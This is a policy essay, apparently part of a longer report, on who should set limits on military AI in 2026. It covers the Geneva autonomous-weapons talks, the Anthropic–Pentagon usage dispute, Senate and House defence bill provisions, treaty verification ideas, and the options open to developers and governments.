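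*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the proposal's wording. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, and his account of closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening diplomats had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the proposal. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. In the early hours of Saturday the treaty's supporters gave up the promise of a binding result. At about 2 a.m. the draft still offered to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

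The group of experts now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and members will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as significant progress because the need for consensus had ruled out a treaty mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. A mandate to draft text does go further than what the talks had before, but the United States or Russia can still block the result in 2028, and neither has given a reason to expect otherwise.

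According to Jurist, the United States argued for voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Neither argument depends on a rival cheating. A state that expects only a small advantage from autonomy ought to welcome negotiations, because it would lose little by talking and could become more confident in the other side. Refusing even the word "negotiate" suggests that a government expects a large advantage from autonomy or wants to stay unrestricted whatever its rivals do.

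States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as states did over anti-personnel mines in 1997 after talks under the same consensus rule disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty, but it still changed what many other armies did. Rivalry has since weakened that treaty too. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it, citing the threat from Russia.

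## Who should set the limits: executives, legislatures, companies or treaties

The Geneva talks will run until the end of 2028, but armies are already buying and using models, so somebody is setting the limits now. In the Nguyen and Horowitz assessment of Trump's memorandum, Nguyen wrote that the Anthropic dispute had left open whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress gets to set them. A treaty would also give other governments a say.

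### The executive

Thayer made the executive's case most directly, in his response to Lin's August ruling. He wrote that a company can't expect to benefit from a place inside military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argued that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people", not to "profit-seeking corporations".

Thayer also concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that courts can review national security decisions. His principle therefore supports ending a contract with Anthropic, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with the company.

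The main objection is that voters can punish a president only for what they know about, and they seldom learn how an agency uses a classified tool. A president can also change the rules without a vote, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's prohibitions. The privacy group EPIC pointed out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump put no comparable framework in their place.

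Defenders of the executive can reply that elections are an imprecise check, but nobody elects a company's managers. Horowitz, though no admirer of this White House, agrees that responsibility should run through a human chain of command, and notes that experts from both parties have argued this for years.

Thayer's argument is strongest against a supplier that decides case by case. No commander should have to phone a company during an operation, which was Michael's complaint about Anthropic's talk of exceptions. A limit agreed before the sale is different because the commander knows the limit and can plan around it or buy something else.

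### The developer

Anthropic justified its limit on autonomous weapons by claiming to know, as the Pentagon did not, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them. Its limit on surveillance rested on a judgement about government power. Engineers have no special authority on that subject, so Anthropic had to rely on a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse.

Four technology trade associations defended that freedom in the D.C. Circuit, arguing in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a supply chain finding. If an agency can do that while skipping the safeguards Congress wrote, they said, the procurement system "protects no one", and technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. They also argued the government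 can't compel a company to alter an "expressive product".

The associations argue that suppliers need predictable rules. That argument would apply equally to a company with a foolish usage policy, so it supports a supplier's right to decline but does not show that developers should decide what the military does.

Their forecast has not come true for the largest developers so far. Google signed its classified agreement two months after Anthropic's designation, and smaller firms wanted to take part. The forecast may still be right about companies that never bid, since nobody counts them.

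Limits set by companies vary from one company to another, so a citizen's protection from profiling would depend on whether an analyst used ChatGPT or Gemini. Developers also have incomplete knowledge, because they can test a model in their own laboratories but may never see the military data it works on. The best reply to these objections is that a developer can decline a sale without knowing better than the government, and that its warnings about reliability are evidence no matter who makes the final decision. If officials punish developers for these warnings, they will presumably hear fewer of them.

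### Congress

Nguyen argued that the authority to set these limits "belongs with Congress". He wanted lawmakers to put the memorandum's main elements, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, into the annual defence bill, because a statute would make a stated position a credible commitment.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to both armed services committees about the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive requires human judgment without defining it, and that officials can rewrite the directive with "no vote in Congress". ARI has also said it wants the Pentagon to be ambitious in adopting military AI, with Congress setting "the rules of the road".

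A statute would also bind every supplier equally, so a developer that wants a limit wouldn't lose the contract to one that doesn't. No company can ensure that alone. If Congress banned a use, the "any lawful use" clause would immediately stop covering it for Google and OpenAI alike, without anyone renegotiating a contract.

Senators introduced at least six bills on military AI in the first half of 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them section by section.

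| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act | Coons, Reed | Testing and certification; an exemption for supervised weapons judged "safer and more reliable", if Congress is notified and doesn't object |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff | A named commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with realistic numbers of civilians present |
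| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Three bans: nuclear launch, domestic surveillance, and lethal force without human judgment; a waiver for the last |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Human review of uncertain outputs; audits; notice to Congress, with delay allowed |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Training and design that help commanders understand a weapon; records of targeting decisions |
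| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act | Kelly, Cotton | Study of what AI does to operators' skills and performance |

The sponsors made similar arguments. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes some command decisions as "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Gillibrand, quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, said the aim was "not to stifle technological progress". Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo. This protection may matter more than it sounds, because outsiders cannot see into classified networks.

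The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its version of the defence bill in June. The draft closely follows the Coons–Reed bill and takes the three bans from Slotkin's, but drops her waiver. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) calls this the committee's first attempt to regulate the technology. The ban on domestic surveillance covers monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting "individuals in the US". On its face, that would protect non-citizens in the country, such as foreign students, whereas EPIC complains that Trump's memorandum mentions only the privacy of American citizens.

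Under section 1647 of the draft, commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and would have to understand the context in which it operates. The Pentagon would sort its systems into two tiers by how much human judgment each needs. The section covers both weapons and AI that supports targeting. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Hudson Institute analyst Clark said that the Pentagon had used many such tools to plan strikes in Iran and would now need "some kind of governance around those too".

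The committee's draft has weak spots. The Arms Control Association found its surveillance wording less specific than that of rival Democratic bills. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon proposed this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

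The House version is less demanding. It would require a reporting programme for AI incidents and an update of the weapons directive that also covers software that "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force. Another section would require new doctrine for autonomous systems but prescribes no particular safeguards.

None of it appears to be law as of early December. The House committee approved its text 44–12 and the Senate committee 18–9, MeriTalk reported. The bill then became caught up in disputes unrelated to AI. On 14 July a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50–46, according to MeriTalk. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the result to the Iran war. Eight days later the House passed its version 216–212. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that House leaders had arranged to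 attach a voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate.

In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing a House bill with a Senate committee draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Once the Senate passes its version, negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on one text, and they could drop any of the AI provisions. A separate bipartisan Senate bill from October is milder, with reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

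The previous year's defence act, which did pass, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its own autonomous weapons directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act also created an AI steering committee, but LawAI noted that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget.

The best objection to leaving the limits to Congress is that it may set none, or set them badly. Even when lawmakers agree on an AI provision, it can fail because they disagree about Iran. However, the defence bill gives Congress another chance every year, and a limit in statute is as hard to repeal as it was to pass. Horowitz raises the more awkward worry that parts of the administration may not feel bound by rules that Congress makes.

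A statute might do less than it seems to, even if the military obeys it. Nearly every bill relies on human judgment, but none sets a minimum time for exercising it. Just Security reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, about ten times the earlier capacity. If one officer spent half an hour on each target, the work would take 500 hours, or about 42 officers on twelve-hour shifts. With five officers, each target would get less than four minutes. The effect of requiring human judgment therefore depends partly on staffing, which the bills leave to the Pentagon.

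### A treaty

The remaining objection to a national statute is that rivals won't follow it. The Senate Armed Services Committee presents its own bill as a way to "preserve our competitive edge". Supporters of treaties answer that rivalry is why limits must be mutual, and why each side needs good reason to think the other is keeping them.

A treaty limiting military AI would need verification, which is difficult for software. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. To verify a rule that a person must approve every strike, an inspector would have to learn what software a drone carries, whether the software waits for approval, and whether anybody changed it afterwards.

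Identifying the software is the easiest part. A computer can reduce any file to a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Each state could deposit the fingerprints of its approved weapons software, and inspectors could check drones picked at random. If one drone in ten carried a forbidden version, inspectors who checked 20 would have a 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%, chance of finding at least one. Checking five would give them only about a 41% chance.

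But a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the program does, so somebody trusted by both sides would have to read the code, which armies guard closely. An army could also load the forbidden version the day after the inspectors left. Sealed logs would help. Each system would record who approved a strike and when, and a state accused of cheating would open the records to neutral experts. The Senate committee's draft would already require American systems to keep records of how they select targets, so some of the necessary record-keeping might exist anyway. Logs can't prevent cheating, but they could help a rival find out sooner, provided nobody forges them.

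Sceptics of treaties have a strong precedent in the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Supporters can reply that states should begin with promises that neither side gains much by breaking, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and develop inspection methods before attempting an agreement on drones. This approach would be slow, and it would not restrict surveillance at home, which other states have no stake in limiting.

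### What the disagreement turns on

People who disagree about who should decide often disagree first about whether the law already forbids the uses that worry Anthropic. The law of war bans attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever machine carries them out. But no American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, and lawyers regard buying Americans' data from brokers as currently legal. Nguyen credits Trump's memorandum with a firm line against *unlawful* domestic surveillance, but that doesn't resolve the dispute about lawful surveillance. Anthropic has the better evidence on this point, and the committee's decision to write its own bans suggests that its members also saw a gap in the law.

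The choice also depends on whether courts can police secret programmes. They have done well at reviewing the government's actions against Anthropic, because the company knew what had happened and could sue. A person under secret surveillance usually doesn't know. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that anyone was monitoring them. Later that year Edward Snowden leaked documents about the bulk collection of phone records. The leak made it possible for judges to review that programme, and in 2015 an appeals court held it illegal. Courts check strikes abroad even less, since American judges have generally refused to second-guess them. This favours limits that work before anything goes wrong, such as a statutory ban or a refusal built into the model.

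Then there is reliability, which Anthropic treats as an engineering matter and the Pentagon as a matter for commanders. Both are partly right. Just Security cites early tests of Maven in which the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. Those are measurements, and whoever has the test data can settle them. (They are also old, and today's systems may do much better.)

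Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver only if a weapon's error rate is no higher than a trained person's, but this doesn't limit the total number of mistakes. If the software matches the analysts' 84% accuracy and the army then processes ten times as many targets, mistakes rise from 16 in 100 to 160 in 1,000. An identification mistake doesn't always lead to a wrongful strike, but somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and for what military gain. Developers should supply the figures, but they have no better claim than anyone else to make that decision.

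### What a developer can do

Declining military work at the start is a developer's cleanest choice. Even Thayer accepts it, and in France it keeps a company out of reach of the state's priority orders. The developer loses the revenue and any influence over how the military uses AI. To prevent indirect military access, it also has to bar resellers from supplying armed forces and keep its best weights unpublished. If defence contractors already build on its model, the developer is in the supply chain even if it has signed nothing.

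A developer that prefers to negotiate should do so while the buyer still lacks a good alternative. OpenAI got its extra surveillance wording in the days after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. The wording should name the forbidden act rather than rely on "applicable law", which may change. The risk of insisting on restrictions has grown since September, because the D.C. Circuit has shown that the government can treat a supplier's insistence as part of a supply chain risk. A small company might reasonably decide that it can't afford that fight.

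A developer could instead accept broad terms and keep a right to leave. A long notice period in the contract would address much of the Pentagon's worry about sudden cut-offs. Replacing Claude took about seven months, so nine months' notice would probably have covered it. But a right to leave over misuse is little use to a developer that can't see how its model is used, so it needs cleared staff on site, access to logs, or a model that stays on its own servers. Trump's June memorandum makes all such terms harder to get from American agencies.

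Joining a common standard would best protect a developer from being undercut, if antitrust law allowed it. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill. No such exemption appears to have become law. Until one does, companies are probably safer agreeing on how to test reliability, and publishing the results, than agreeing on which customers or uses to refuse. But any joint standard tends to settle at a level its least scrupulous member is comfortable with.

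### What a government can do

A government can insist on being allowed every lawful use and replace suppliers that object. This gives it simple contracts and full control, but it loses some expertise. Horowitz asked how the United States benefits from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. The Pentagon's answer is that it has others, which is adequate only while the others are about as good. If a government also punishes suppliers that object, companies may sign quickly out of fear, but their engineers may also keep their doubts about reliability to themselves.

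A military can accept a supplier's limits and use another supplier for the work those limits exclude. This costs money, since the military must run several models and train people on each, but the Pentagon has decided to keep several. The arrangement would be pointless if a supplier's limits excluded most of what the military needs.

A ministry that ran open-weight models or trained its own would not be bound by any supplier's terms. But it would have to find and fix the model's failures itself, and the model would usually be weaker than the best commercial systems. This may still be the better choice for a smaller state worried about Washington.

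Of these choices, only legislation limits the government's own later conduct, which makes it valuable but also leads officials to resist it. A legislature that wants the limit to hold should define the human judgment it requires, fund the testing, and give employees with security clearances a protected way to report violations. The limit would reduce military flexibility somewhat, and a rival may not accept the same restriction. Lawmakers could address that objection by requiring a review every few years or allowing waivers with congressional approval, though each waiver would give other states more reason to doubt the commitment.
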